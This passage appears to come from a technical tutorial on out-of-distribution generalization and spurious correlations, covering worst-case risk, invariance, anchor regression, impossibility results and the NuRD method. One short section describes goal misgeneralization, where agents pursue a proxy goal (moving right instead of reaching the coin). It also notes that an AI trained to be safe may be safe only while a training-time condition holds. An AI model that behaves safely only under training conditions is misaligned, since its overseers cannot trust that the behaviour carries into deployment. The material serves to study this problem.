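In the two-clue example, colour agrees with the label at rate $q$, so the colour rule has a risk of $1-q$. The shape rule has a risk of 0.25 whatever $q$ is. The colour rule therefore has the lower worst-case risk if $q$ is guaranteed to stay above 0.75, and the shape rule does if $q$ may fall below 0.75.

No other predictor improves on the shape rule in the second case. Following shape is optimal for any $q$ between 0.25 and 0.75, so every predictor has a risk of at least 0.25 there. Even if the family contains only the training distribution ($q=0.9$) and the test distribution ($q=0.1$), no predictor has a lower worst-case risk than the shape rule. Risk is linear in the group shares, so a predictor's risk at $q=0.5$ is the average of its risks at 0.9 and 0.1. Since that average is at least 0.25, at least one of the two risks must be 0.25 or more.

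This protection lowers accuracy by 15 percentage points if colour continues to agree with the label 90% of the time, and by 5 points if agreement falls to 80%. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how likely a reversal is. Suppose that a test environment has $q=0.1$ with probability $\pi$ and $q=0.9$ otherwise. The colour rule's expected risk is then $0.1+0.8\pi$, which is below shape's risk of 0.25 as long as $\pi$ is below 18.75%. If one environment in ten is reversed, following colour is better on average, with a risk of 0.18. Colour is also better under the quantile objective at $\alpha=0.85$, since its risk is 0.1 in 90% of environments. At $\alpha=0.95$ shape is better, because the quantile falls in the reversed environments, where colour's risk is 0.9.

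The 75% threshold applies to the loss that only counts mistakes. Suppose instead that the predictor outputs probabilities, and that the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the true class. If $q$ is at least 0.6, the worst-case choice is the predictor that would be optimal at exactly 0.6, because a higher $q$ lowers its expected loss. This predictor gives some weight to colour. When shape indicates class 1 and colour indicates class 0, its odds are 2 to 1 for class 1, whereas shape alone would give 3 to 1. Ignoring colour is the worst-case choice only if $q$ may fall to 0.5 or below.

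Some distributions are harder than others for every predictor, and worst-case risk doesn't adjust for this. Puli and colleagues instead measure how far a predictor's probabilities are from the best possible ones on the same test distribution. Applying the same idea to error rates can reverse the ranking of shape and colour. If $q$ lies between 0.7 and 0.9, the colour rule has the higher worst-case risk, 0.30 against 0.25. But compared with the best rule for each distribution, the colour rule is at most 5 points worse, while the shape rule is as much as 15 points worse, at $q=0.9$.

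### Estimating a quantile from training environments

The quantile objective requires an estimate of how risk varies between environments. In the two training environments of Colored MNIST, the colour rule has error rates of 20% and 10%, while the shape rule has an error rate of 25% in both. Even minimising the worst risk over these two environments would therefore favour the colour rule.

Eastwood and colleagues avoid this problem by fitting a smooth distribution to the training risks, with a tail that extends beyond the highest risk observed. If the fitted distribution is normal, its $\alpha$-quantile is the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. The colour rule's two risks have a mean of 15% and a standard deviation of about 7 points. When $\alpha$ is above about 0.92, the rule's estimated quantile exceeds 25% and the shape rule looks better. Raising $\alpha$ thus penalises differences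 in risk between environments more heavily.

In 2022 experiments on Colored MNIST, this method reached a test accuracy of 71.4%, compared with 27.9% for ERM and 29.0% for a method that minimised the higher of the two training risks. A network trained on greyscale digits, which could not use colour, reached 72.1%. But the method had to start from a network already trained by ERM, and from random weights it reached only 53.4%. With two environments, $\alpha$ is hard to interpret as a probability and is more like a setting for how cautious the predictor should be.

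The predictor with the lowest average loss can have a much higher loss than another predictor in the worst environment. On OGB-MolPCBA, a molecule dataset with 43,793 test environments, ERM had the lowest average loss, 0.051, against 0.053 for the quantile method at $\alpha=0.99$. In the worst environment, however, ERM's loss was 16.04 and the quantile method's was 7.16. The test environments contain only 3.6 molecules on average, so a few unusual molecules may account for much of that gap.

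For $\alpha$ to be the probability of success, the training and test environments must be independent draws from the same distribution. Eastwood and colleagues admit that this is rarely true, because hospitals share funders and service providers. They suggest choosing 100 American hospitals at random, training on their data, and using the system in all American hospitals. The guarantee would cover roughly a fraction $\alpha$ of those hospitals, but it would not extend to hospitals that open later or change their equipment.

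### Invariance for a single input

The objectives above concern average errors. Another approach is to require that the attribute make no difference to any individual prediction. People often test language systems for this, for example by changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" in a review and checking whether the predicted sentiment changes.

Veitch and colleagues formalise this requirement as counterfactual invariance. Let $X(a)$ be the input that would have occurred if the attribute had been $a$ and everything else the same. A predictor is counterfactually invariant if

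$$f(X(a))=f(X(a'))$$

for every pair of attribute values $a$ and $a'$, except on a set of inputs that has probability zero. The shape rule satisfies this, since repainting an image leaves its shape alone.

In most datasets each input occurs with only one attribute value, so nobody can check directly whether a predictor meets the definition. Veitch and colleagues instead derive an independence condition that every counterfactually invariant predictor must satisfy. The condition depends on the causal graph.

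| How the data arise | What the predictions must be independent of |
|---|---|
| The label causes the input | the attribute, among examples with the same label |
| The input causes the label, and a common cause may link label and attribute | the attribute, across the whole dataset |
| The input causes the label, and selection may link label and attribute | the attribute, among examples with the same label |

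The second row assumes no selection, and the third assumes no common cause. The third also assumes that the association is "purely spurious", which means that once we know the attribute, the part of the input it doesn't affect contains all the input's information about the label.

A predictor can satisfy the right condition without being invariant, because independence constrains the distribution of predictions, not whether an individual prediction changes when the colour does. Suppose that each image in the two-clue example had two shape clues, an animal's head and its tail. Each clue is right 75% of the time, and given the label, the clues are independent of each other and of colour. A rule that uses the head in red images and the tail in green ones is wrong 25% of the time in every group, and its predictions are independent of colour within each class. Yet repainting a red image green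 changes the prediction whenever head and tail disagree, which happens in 37.5% of images.

This rule has the same risk throughout the family, so if only error rates matter, it is as good as following the head alone, but it would still fail the repainting test. Veitch and colleagues add that the independence condition can miss an effect of the attribute if some attribute values never occur in training, or if the causal graph omits a common cause of the attribute and the input.

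Their 2021 experiments suggest that the condition is still useful. They changed the spelling of "the" and "a" in clothing reviews to encode a random binary attribute, then trained networks to predict the review's score. When they penalised dependence within each label, which was the right condition for these data, changing the spelling altered as few as 1.4% of predictions, compared with 2.8% at best for the other penalty. In a second task, the label was whether a product was tagged as clothing, and the attribute was sentiment. There, the wrong penalty made predictions more sensitive to swapped adjectives than no penalty did.

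### Between ordinary and invariant prediction

Full invariance protects against shifts of any size, which is wasteful if only small ones can happen. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) introduces a method for predicting numerical values in which the user chooses how large a shift to guard against. The method uses a variable called the anchor, such as the experimental batch, which influences the other variables but is not influenced by them.

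Let $W$ be the anchor and $r=Y-bX$ the error of a linear prediction with coefficient $b$. All variables have mean zero. For a batch indicator, anchor regression chooses $b$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-\mathbb{E}[r\mid W])^2\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbb{E}[r\mid W])^2\big]$$

The first term measures how much errors vary within each batch, and the second measures how far the average error in each batch is from zero. With $\gamma=1$, the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error, so minimising them gives least squares. A larger $\gamma$ pushes the average errors in different batches closer together.

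Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate this with a small system. The anchor $W$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, $H$ is a hidden variable, and

$$X=W+H+\varepsilon_X,\qquad Y=X+2H+\varepsilon_Y$$

where $H$ and the two noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Increasing $X$ by one unit raises $Y$ by one unit, so the causal coefficient is 1. But a high $X$ is also a sign of a high $H$, which raises $Y$ further, so least squares gives a coefficient of 5/3.

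Suppose that at test something shifts $X$ by a fixed amount $t$, so that $X=t+H+\varepsilon_X$. Substituting this into $Y-bX$ gives an expected squared error of

$$(3-b)^2+(1-b)^2+1+t^2(1-b)^2$$

This is exactly the anchor objective with $t^2$ in place of $\gamma$. It grows with the size of the shift, so minimising the anchor objective minimises the worst-case error over all shifts up to $\sqrt{\gamma}$. The solution is $b=(4+\gamma)/(2+\gamma)$, which moves from 2 at $\gamma=0$ towards the causal coefficient as $\gamma$ grows. The formula gives these errors:

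| Setting | Coefficient | No shift | Shift of 1 | Shift of √5 | Shift of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\gamma=0$ | 2 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 8.00 | 19.00 |
| $\gamma=1$ (least squares) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 3.67 | 5.44 | 10.33 |
| $\gamma=5$ | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.10 | 4.43 | 5.33 |
| $\gamma\to\infty$ (causal) | 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The causal coefficient has the same error at every shift, and for small shifts its error is the largest of the four. It has a lower error than the setting $\gamma=5$ only when the shift exceeds $\sqrt{12}$, or about 3.5.

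Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that the same equality between penalty and worst case holds for linear systems in general, but only for shifts in the directions the anchor moved the variables during training. These shifts change averages, whereas correlation shift changes group shares, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to the two-clue example. The compromise is still similar to the one under logarithmic loss, where the worst-case predictor gave colour less weight as the lowest possible $q$ fell towards 0.5.

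The causal coefficient isn't always a safe choice either. If the shift affects the hidden variable $H$ instead of $X$, the error is $5+4t^2$ with the causal coefficient and $3+t^2$ with a coefficient of 2. The causal predictor is then worse at every size of shift, and the gap grows as the shift gets larger. A large $\gamma$ also doesn't always lead to the causal coefficient. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) describes a linear system in which anchor regression, with the environment as its anchor, doesn't recover the causal solution as $\gamma$ goes to infinity.

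### When the invariant predictor is the worst-case choice

Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, give conditions under which invariance is optimal. They assume that, for some subset $S$ of the input features, the distribution of the label $Y$ given $X_S$ is the same in every training environment. They also assume that this distribution stays the same at test, which nobody can check from training data. Their main theorem covers linear prediction with squared error, and they also prove a nonlinear version.

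The shift family contains essentially every distribution that preserves the relation between $X_S$ and $Y$. Under these conditions, the predictor that gives the average label for each value of $X_S$ has the lowest worst-case risk.

The argument is similar to the one for the shape rule. For any distribution in the family, there is a counterpart in which $X_S$ and $Y$ are distributed as before but the other features are independent of both. The invariant predictor ignores those features, so its risk is the same in the two distributions. In the counterpart the other features are useless, so no predictor does better than the invariant one. Any other predictor therefore has a worst-case risk at least as high. The argument works only if the counterpart is also in the family. If colour is guaranteed to agree with the label at least 80% of the time, colour is not useless in any distribution in the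 family, and it no longer follows that the shape rule is optimal.

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also compare average performance in a model where the strength of one feature's association with the label varies randomly between environments. If the mean strength is zero, the invariant predictor does at least as well, on average over test environments, as least squares fitted to the pooled training data. If the mean is not zero, this is guaranteed only when the strength varies enough. When it varies little, using the feature may improve average performance.

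Counterfactual invariance can discard useful information even when the family is large. Veitch and colleagues give the example of an enthusiastic reviewer who writes a longer, more detailed review, which readers find more helpful. Sentiment affects length, so a predictor that is invariant to sentiment must ignore length, even though length would help to predict helpfulness in every distribution. They prove that the best counterfactually invariant predictor does not, in general, have the best worst-case performance. It does under further conditions, chiefly that the association is purely spurious, that parts of the input like length add nothing to the prediction, and that no attribute value occurs with only one label.

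*Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) shows that a predictor built on all the stable features can have a higher worst-case risk than one built on only some of them. It proposes estimating the worst-case risk for each subset of the stable features and choosing the subset with the lowest.

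## Why can no learner succeed without assumptions?

To choose the best predictor for a shift family, we have to know the family, including which features keep their relation to the label. We can't learn this from training data alone, however many examples we have. A small change to the two-clue example shows why.

### Two worlds with the same training data

Suppose that shape and colour agree in every training image, and that both always give the correct label. This could happen in two worlds. In the shape world, the label always follows shape, and colour only happens to match it in training. In the colour world, the roles of shape and colour are swapped. The training distribution is identical in the two worlds.

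At test, the classifier receives images whose clues disagree. There are only two classes, so its prediction for such an image matches exactly one of the clues, which makes it right in one world and wrong in the other. If the test images are the same in both worlds, then for any predictor $f$,

$$\text{Acc}_{shape}(f)+\text{Acc}_{colour}(f)=1$$

A predictor's accuracies in the two worlds sum to 100%, so a predictor that is 90% accurate in one is 10% accurate in the other, and none exceeds 50% in both. Choosing predictions at random doesn't help, because the expected accuracies also sum to 100%.

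*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) makes the same point about a network that learns to distinguish cats from dogs. Two hypotheses can fit the training photographs equally well and be almost equally easy for the network to represent, yet predict opposite labels at test time. Success then depends on which hypothesis the learning algorithm favours by default. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) applies the argument to AI safety. If some condition holds throughout training but not in deployment, training an AI to be safe is indistinguishable from training it to be safe only while that condition holds.

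### Partial correlation leaves the ambiguity in place

In the original example, the clues disagree in 30% of training images, but a learner can't tell from these images which association will change at test. Suppose there are two possible worlds. The shape world is the original example, where only colour's agreement with the label changes at test. In the colour world, colour's agreement stays at 90% and shape's falls from 75% to 25%.

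| Predictor | Accuracy in training | At test, shape world | At test, colour world |
|---|---|---|---|
| follows shape | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| follows colour | 90% | 10% | 90% |

The two test accuracies again add up to 100% for every predictor. Swapping the labels 0 and 1 changes an agreement rate of 75% to 25% and one of 10% to 90%, so it converts one test distribution into the other without altering any image. An image whose shape indicates class 1 and whose colour indicates class 0 belongs to class 1 with probability 27/28 in the shape world and 1/28 in the colour world. A learner could not tell the two worlds apart even with unlimited unlabelled test images.

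Each world fits the definition of a shift family in which one attribute varies. The attribute is colour in the shape world and shape in the colour world. We therefore need to know which feature is the attribute, not only that one attribute's association with the label may change while everything else is fixed. As Puli and colleagues observe, any single distribution has a fixed relation between input and label, so finding a spurious correlation requires something beyond that distribution.

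*Nuisances via Negativa* proves that for any learning algorithm given only inputs and labels from one training distribution, there is a family of distributions in which some predictor is 90% accurate on every member, but the algorithm does no better than 50% on at least one. The proof uses two families that share a training distribution. Any predictor that is more than 50% accurate on every member of one family is less than 50% accurate on at least one member of the other.

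The theorem rules out an algorithm that is guaranteed to do well in both worlds. But a network that happens to rely on shape will still do well in the shape world.

### A coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied the same ambiguity in programs that learn to act by receiving rewards. One experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player, or agent, starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earns 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else.

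The training levels differed in many ways, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. An agent that went for the coin would have received the same rewards as one that just moved right. At test, the researchers put the coin in a random accessible place. The agent still handled the obstacles competently, but it generally went to the end of the level instead of to the coin.

An agent can also pick up the coin by accident on its way to the end. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent collected the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent, so collecting the coin is weak evidence that an agent was looking for it.

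Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which training with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere at test. In such levels, moving right no longer earns the same reward as reaching the coin, so the rewards distinguish the two goals. This still assumes that the rule for giving rewards stays the same at test.

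Another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments is even closer to the two-clue example. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked the way. Choosing the gem is a mistake if the designers wanted lines, but not if they wanted yellow things, and the training rewards would have been the same in either case.

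The 2023 study also tested an agent that kept learning on the test levels without any information about rewards. It went back for the coin where the standard agent stayed stuck. But those levels would have looked the same if the reward had been for reaching the right-hand end, so the agent's preference for the coin must have come partly from the algorithm's design.

### Similar inputs are not enough

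A learner with unlabelled test inputs can at least check how much they resemble the training inputs. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, asked when this is enough for success. They considered three assumptions:

- Covariate shift: the probability of each label given the input is the same in training and test.
- Similar inputs: the training and test distributions of inputs are close.
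- A shared good predictor: some predictor in the class $H$ available to the learner has a low error rate on both distributions.

To measure closeness, they use

$$d=2\sup_A |P_{tr}(A)-P_{te}(A)|$$

where $A$ ranges over the sets of inputs on which two predictors in $H$ disagree. Let $\lambda$ be the lowest sum of training and test error that a single predictor in $H$ achieves. Ben-David and other co-authors had proved in 2006 that the training and test errors of any predictor in $H$ differ by at most $\lambda+d$. If both quantities are small, ERM works. The 2010 theorems show that covariate shift can't replace either of them.

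Whole numbers give a simple example of training and test inputs that are close even though no predictor in $H$ does well on both. Suppose the training inputs are the odd numbers from 1 to 2,000, all with label 0, and the test inputs are the even numbers in that range. Each predictor in $H$ assigns label 1 to numbers below some threshold and label 0 to the rest. Two predictors disagree only on the numbers between their thresholds, and any such range contains almost the same share of the odd numbers as of the even ones. The distance $d$ is therefore at most 0.002.

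The even numbers might all have label 0 or all have label 1. Covariate shift holds in both cases, because no number occurs in both training and test. The training labels and test inputs are also the same in both cases, so any predictor's test errors in the two cases add up to 1. Assuming that one threshold rule predicts well in both training and test would rule out one case, because no threshold rule can give odd numbers one label and even numbers the other. But nobody can check that assumption without test labels.

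The general theorem requires the flexibility of $H$ to be small compared with the number of possible inputs. Under that condition, there are training and test inputs, as close to each other as one likes, on which every learner can fail. For any learner and any sample sizes, some labelling of these inputs satisfies covariate shift but gives the learner a test error of at least 50% with probability at least one half.

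A shared good predictor isn't enough either if the training and test inputs are distributed very differently. Suppose training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and test inputs all lie above 0.99. Training labels are 1 up to 0.97, 0 from there to 0.99, and 1 above that. If the test labels are all 1, a rule that always predicts 1 is wrong on 2% of training inputs and no test inputs. If the test labels are all 0, a rule that predicts 1 up to 0.97 and 0 above it is wrong on 1% of training inputs and no test inputs. Each case has a good shared predictor, but the two predictors are different. As before, the training and test points can alternate above 0.99, so covariate shift holds in both cases.

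A common remedy is to give more weight to training examples that resemble the test inputs. Here the learner would then choose the rule that always predicts 1 instead of the threshold at 0.97. Test error would fall from 100% to 0% in the first case and rise from 0% to 100% in the second.

Correlation shift usually violates covariate shift, but the theorems still matter, because dropping an assumption can't make a guarantee easier to obtain. The 2006 bound doesn't help in the two-clue example. The shape rule has an error rate of 25% in both training and test, so $\lambda$ is 0.5. The clues disagree in 30% of training images and 70% of test images, so $d$ is 0.8. The bound therefore limits the difference between training and test error to 1.3, but error rates can't differ by more than 1.

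Many methods try to learn features that have the same distribution in training and test. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a counterexample showing that such features, even with a low training error, don't guarantee success at test.

### Why a limit on the distance does not help by itself

Another idea is to assume that the test distribution lies within some distance of the training distribution, and to minimise the worst-case risk over all distributions that close. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, show that this can lead straight back to the ERM classifier. They measure distance by an $f$-divergence,

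$$D_f(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_p\!\left[f\!\left(\frac{q}{p}\right)\right]$$

where $p$ is the training distribution, $q$ is a possible test distribution, and $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$. The shift family is a ball containing every $q$ with divergence at most $\delta$ that gives no probability to examples impossible in training.

Choosing a $q$ reweights the training examples. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the worst $q$ moves as much weight as possible from correctly classified examples to misclassified ones. Which misclassified examples gain the weight doesn't affect the risk, and because the divergence is convex, spreading the weight evenly among them keeps the divergence smallest. The worst-case risk therefore depends only on the predictor's training error rate $e$, and this risk rises with $e$ until it reaches 1. So the predictor with the lowest training error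 also has the lowest worst-case risk.

With $f(t)=(t-1)^2$, the worst-case risk is

$$e+\sqrt{\delta\,e(1-e)}$$

until it reaches 1, where it stays. In the two-clue example, the test distribution with reversed colours has a divergence of 64/9, or about 7.1, from the training distribution. A ball of that radius only just includes it. The colour rule's worst-case risk is then 0.9, but the shape rule's is 1, because the ball also contains a distribution in which shape is always wrong. Even a ball large enough to include the reversal therefore favours colour. Once the radius reaches 9, both rules have a worst-case risk of 1, and the objective can't distinguish them.

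The result for error rates holds for any class of predictors, and for both finite samples and whole distributions, as long as the lowest worst-case risk is below 1. In practice, people train classifiers with smoother losses. For common losses of this kind, Hu and colleagues prove that if the class contains essentially all functions and $f$ is differentiable, some solution makes the same decisions as the best classifier for the training distribution. With a restricted class, the solution can differ from that of ordinary ERM. In binary classification, it corresponds to ERM with a steeper loss, which makes training more sensitive to outliers.

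Their remedy is to sort the examples into groups and assume that only each group's share of the data changes, so every example in a group must receive the same weight. If the groups are the four combinations of label and colour, the shape rule's worst-case risk falls to 0.25 at any radius, while the colour rule's is still 0.9 at a radius of 7.1.

Hu and colleagues tested this on a dataset of letters merged into two classes, using the classes as groups. The estimated worst-case error was 36.6% for ERM, 34.7% for the method without groups and 22.5% for the method with groups. But the method with groups had a higher average error than ERM, at 19.3% compared with 14.3%.

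### Information that can break the tie

To decide between the shape world and the colour world, we need either data that would differ between them or a reason to rule one out in advance.

| Information | What would identify colour as the attribute | When it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded attributes | someone records colour and states that its association with the label may change | a different attribute changes |
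| Several environments | colour's agreement with the label varies and shape's doesn't | the environments don't differ in the relevant way |
| Paired or auxiliary data | images of the same object in different colours have the same label | the pairs also differ in a core feature |
| Prior belief | someone decides in advance that shape is the core feature | the belief is wrong for the task |

Recording the attribute helps only if we also assume that its correlation with the label may change. If we recorded both shape and colour without saying which was the attribute, we still couldn't tell the two worlds apart. Similarly, we need to record which environment each example came from, because we can't recover this from pooled data without further assumptions.

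Auxiliary data can take several forms. *Nuisances via Negativa* uses images in which the researchers have destroyed the core features, for example by shuffling patches. If a network can still predict the label from what is left, it must be using the attribute. Unlabelled test images also help if we know that only colour can change. If colour agrees with the label at rate $q$, shape and colour agree in a share $0.25+0.5q$ of images, so a share of 30% means that $q$ is 0.1. A few dozen labelled test images would usually be enough to tell the two worlds apart, since the shape rule is right 75% of the time in one and 25% in the other.

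Chen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Moment Alignment*, identify two main kinds of assumption in the field: those about the causal graph and those about the type of shift. They object that causal graphs are hard to verify and that standard types of shift oversimplify real changes. Their own error bound assumes that the test distribution is a mixture of the training environments. This is also a strong assumption. If colour agrees with the label in 80% of images in one environment and 90% in another, it agrees in 80% to 90% of images in any mixture of the two, so the assumption rules out a reversal of the correlation.

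The belief can also be implicit in an algorithm's defaults, as with the agent that preferred yellow gems to red lines. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* proposes comparing a classifier with a theoretical predictor that no accessible predictor can outperform. If the theoretical predictor avoids the classifier's mistakes, a better general-purpose algorithm might avoid them too. If it makes the same mistakes, people who expect a better answer must rely on assumptions or data that the learner doesn't have.

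## What suffices when the attribute is recorded?

Suppose that someone has recorded the colour of every training image in the two-clue example, and tells us that only colour's association with the label may change. This settles which world we are in. If overlap also holds and $p(x\mid a,y)$ is fixed, we can reconstruct the balanced distribution, in which attribute and label are independent but everything else is as in training:

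$$p_{bal}(y,a,x)=p(y)\,p_{tr}(a)\,p(x\mid a,y)$$

### Reweighting and its cost

The training distribution factorises as $p_{tr}(a)\,p_{tr}(y\mid a)\,p(x\mid a,y)$. Dividing the balanced distribution by it gives the weight that each training example needs:

$$w(y,a)=\frac{p(y)}{p_{tr}(y\mid a)}$$

The factor $p(x\mid a,y)$ cancels, so computing the weight doesn't require a model of the images. Overlap keeps the denominator above zero. Puli and colleagues use this weight to estimate the balanced distribution from data from a single training distribution.

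In the two-clue example, an image whose colour agrees with the label gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and an image whose colour disagrees gets 0.5/0.1, or 5.

| Shape | Colour | Training share | Weight | Balanced share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 67.5% | 0.56 | 37.5% |
| right | wrong | 7.5% | 5 | 37.5% |
| wrong | right | 22.5% | 0.56 | 12.5% |
| wrong | wrong | 2.5% | 5 | 12.5% |

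After reweighting, the colour rule is right 50% of the time and the shape rule 75%, so ERM on the weighted data learns the shape rule.

The price is a noisier estimate, because a few examples carry much of the weight. A standard measure of this is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise average if the loss varied equally in every group. For 1,000 training examples it is

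$$\frac{(\sum_i w_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{1000^2}{900\times 0.556^2+100\times 5^2}=360$$

With two equally common classes and an agreement rate of $r$, the weights are $1/(2r)$ and $1/(2(1-r))$, and the effective sample size of $n$ examples is $4r(1-r)n$. For 1,000 examples, the effective sample size is 640 at 80% agreement, about 40 at 99%, and about 4 at 99.9%.

The alternative to reweighting is subsampling, which discards examples until the groups are equal in size. In this example, it keeps the 100 images whose colour disagrees with the label and 100 of the 900 whose colour agrees. Puli and colleagues cite evidence that subsampling produces more robust networks than reweighting, even though reweighting gives a larger effective sample size (360 rather than 200). This result is connected with how very large networks fit their training data.

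Neither approach works directly if the attribute is something like the border of a photograph, because almost every border occurs only once. In such cases, Puli and colleagues train a network to estimate $p_{tr}(y\mid a)$. If that network memorises its training labels, it assigns each of them a probability of 1, so the weights all become $p(y)$. With equal classes, these weights are identical and reweighting has no effect. To prevent this, Puli and colleagues split the data into parts and compute the weights for each part with a network trained on the others.

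### When balancing is not enough

Balancing removes the association between attribute and label, but the attribute still affects the input. This is harmless in the two-clue example, because shape and colour are separate clues. It can do harm when a single feature depends on both the label and the attribute, as in the numerical family described earlier. There, $a$ is $cy$ plus noise, $x_1$ is $y-a$ plus noise and $x_2$ is $y+a$ plus noise. Puli and colleagues set the variance of the label to 1, and the noise variances to 0.5 for $a$, 1.5 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$.

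In the balanced distribution, $c$ is 0. The best prediction of $y$ there works out as

$$\hat y=\frac{6x_1+10x_2}{23}$$

It gives more weight to $x_2$, the less noisy measurement. Because the two coefficients differ, the attribute doesn't cancel, and $4a/23$ remains in the prediction. This does no systematic harm while $a$ is unrelated to $y$. For other values of $c$, the expected squared error is $[(7-4c)^2+112]/529$. The prediction $(x_1+x_2)/3$, in which the attribute does cancel, has an expected squared error of 1/3 for every $c$.

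| Predictor | $c=1$ (training) | $c=0$ (balanced) | $c=-1$ | $c=-2$ | $c=-4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| best for the balanced distribution | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 1.21 |
| based on $x_1+x_2$ | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| ignores the input | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Puli and colleagues instead score predicted probabilities by their logarithm, which penalises overconfidence. On that score, the balanced predictor does worse than one that ignores the input when $c$ is below about −2.1 or above about 5.6. They give these limits as −1 and 5, from a calculation that treats the noise in $x_1$ and $x_2$ as independent, although both measurements contain the noise in $a$. With either pair of limits, a predictor can be optimal when attribute and label are independent and still fail badly elsewhere in the family.

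### Representations that leave the attribute nothing to add

A representation $r(x)$ is any quantity computed from the input. Puli and colleagues call it uncorrelating if, in the balanced distribution, the label and the attribute are independent given $r(x)$. This means that once $r(x)$ is known, the attribute gives no further information about the label.

The sum $x_1+x_2$ is uncorrelating, since it is $2y$ plus noise unrelated to $a$. The pair $(x_1,x_2)$ is not, because someone who also knew $a$ could subtract it from both measurements and estimate $y$ more precisely. In the two-clue example, shape is uncorrelating, and so is the whole image, because the image already reveals its colour. Colour alone is also uncorrelating, but it doesn't help predict the label in the balanced distribution.

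For an uncorrelating representation, we can add the attribute to the condition without changing the probability of the label. Bayes' rule then gives

$$p_{bal}(y\mid r)=\frac{p(y)\,p(r\mid y,a)}{\sum_{y'}p(y')\,p(r\mid y',a)}$$

for any attribute value $a$ that can occur with $r$. Everything on the right is the same throughout the shift family. Puli and colleagues deduce that this predictor scores at least as well as the overall label frequencies on every test distribution in the family. The improvement is an average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, which is never negative.

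That is a low bar, since colour alone clears it. Their main theorem identifies the best uncorrelating representation. Call $r^*$ maximally blocking if, once we know $r^*(x)$ and the attribute, no other uncorrelating representation tells us anything more about the label. If such an $r^*$ exists, then:

- It scores at least as well as every other uncorrelating representation on every distribution in the family at once.
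- It carries the most information about the label in the balanced distribution.
- Any uncorrelating representation that carries equally much information scores equally well on every distribution.

The proof compares $r^*$ with some other uncorrelating representation $r$ on a test distribution. The difference in their logarithmic scores is the average of $\log[p_{bal}(y\mid r^*)/p_{bal}(y\mid r)]$. Since both are uncorrelating, we can add $a$ to both conditions. Since $r^*$ is maximally blocking, we can also add $r$ to the condition in the numerator. Bayes' rule turns the difference into

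$$\mathbb{E}_{te}\left[\log\frac{p(r^*\mid y,a,r)}{p_{bal}(r^*\mid a,r)}\right]$$

The numerator depends only on $p(x\mid a,y)$, so it is also the distribution of $r^*$ at test. The expression is therefore another average divergence, which can't be negative. In the balanced distribution it equals the difference between the information that $r^*$ and $r$ carry about the label. If that difference is zero, $r$ makes $r^*$ redundant too, and the same argument with the roles swapped shows that the two score equally.

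This is a much stronger guarantee than good worst-case performance, because no uncorrelating rival does better on any test distribution in the family. But it doesn't cover rivals that aren't uncorrelating. At $c=1$ the balanced predictor has a lower squared error than the sum, 0.23 against 0.33, so it is the better choice for someone who expects $c$ to stay near 1.

### The two steps of NuRD

The theorem suggests searching the uncorrelating representations for one that carries the most information about the label in the balanced distribution. Puli and colleagues call their algorithm for this Nuisance-Randomized Distillation (NuRD).

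Its first step constructs balanced data, either by reweighting the training examples as above or by generating new ones. The generative version trains a model of $p(x\mid a,y)$, draws labels and attributes independently of each other, and generates an input for each pair.

The second step trains a representation $r$ and a predictor $p_\theta$ together on these data, to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{bal}[\log p_\theta(y\mid r(x))]-\lambda\, I_{bal}([y,r(x)];a)$$

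The mutual information $I$ is zero only if the label and the representation are jointly independent of the attribute. To estimate it, NuRD trains another network, the critic, to distinguish real combinations of label, representation and attribute from ones in which the attribute comes from a different example. If the critic can't tell them apart, the penalty is close to zero. Training alternates between the critic and the predictor.

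NuRD's penalty is stricter than the theorem requires. Penalising only dependence between label and attribute given $r(x)$ would match the definition, but training could then get stuck on a useless representation such as $x_2-x_1$, which is uncorrelating because it contains only the attribute and noise. The stricter penalty rules out this representation, but also some useful ones. For example, a test result might match the label 90% of the time on one machine and 50% on another, with the input revealing which machine produced it. The best predictor then weights the result according to the machine. This predictor is uncorrelating, but NuRD's penalty discourages it, as does requiring counterfactual invariance.

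The 2021 experiments tested NuRD on three image tasks in which the association reversed between training and test. The Colored MNIST task used only the digits 0 and 1 and had the same agreement rates as the two-clue example. In the Waterbirds task, the attribute was the photograph's border. In the pneumonia task, the attribute was the part of the X-ray outside the lungs, and 90% of the sick patients' X-rays came from one collection while 90% of the healthy patients' came from another.

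| Test accuracy | ERM | NuRD, generated data | NuRD, reweighted data | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 10% | 68% | 75% | 75%, the best possible without colour |
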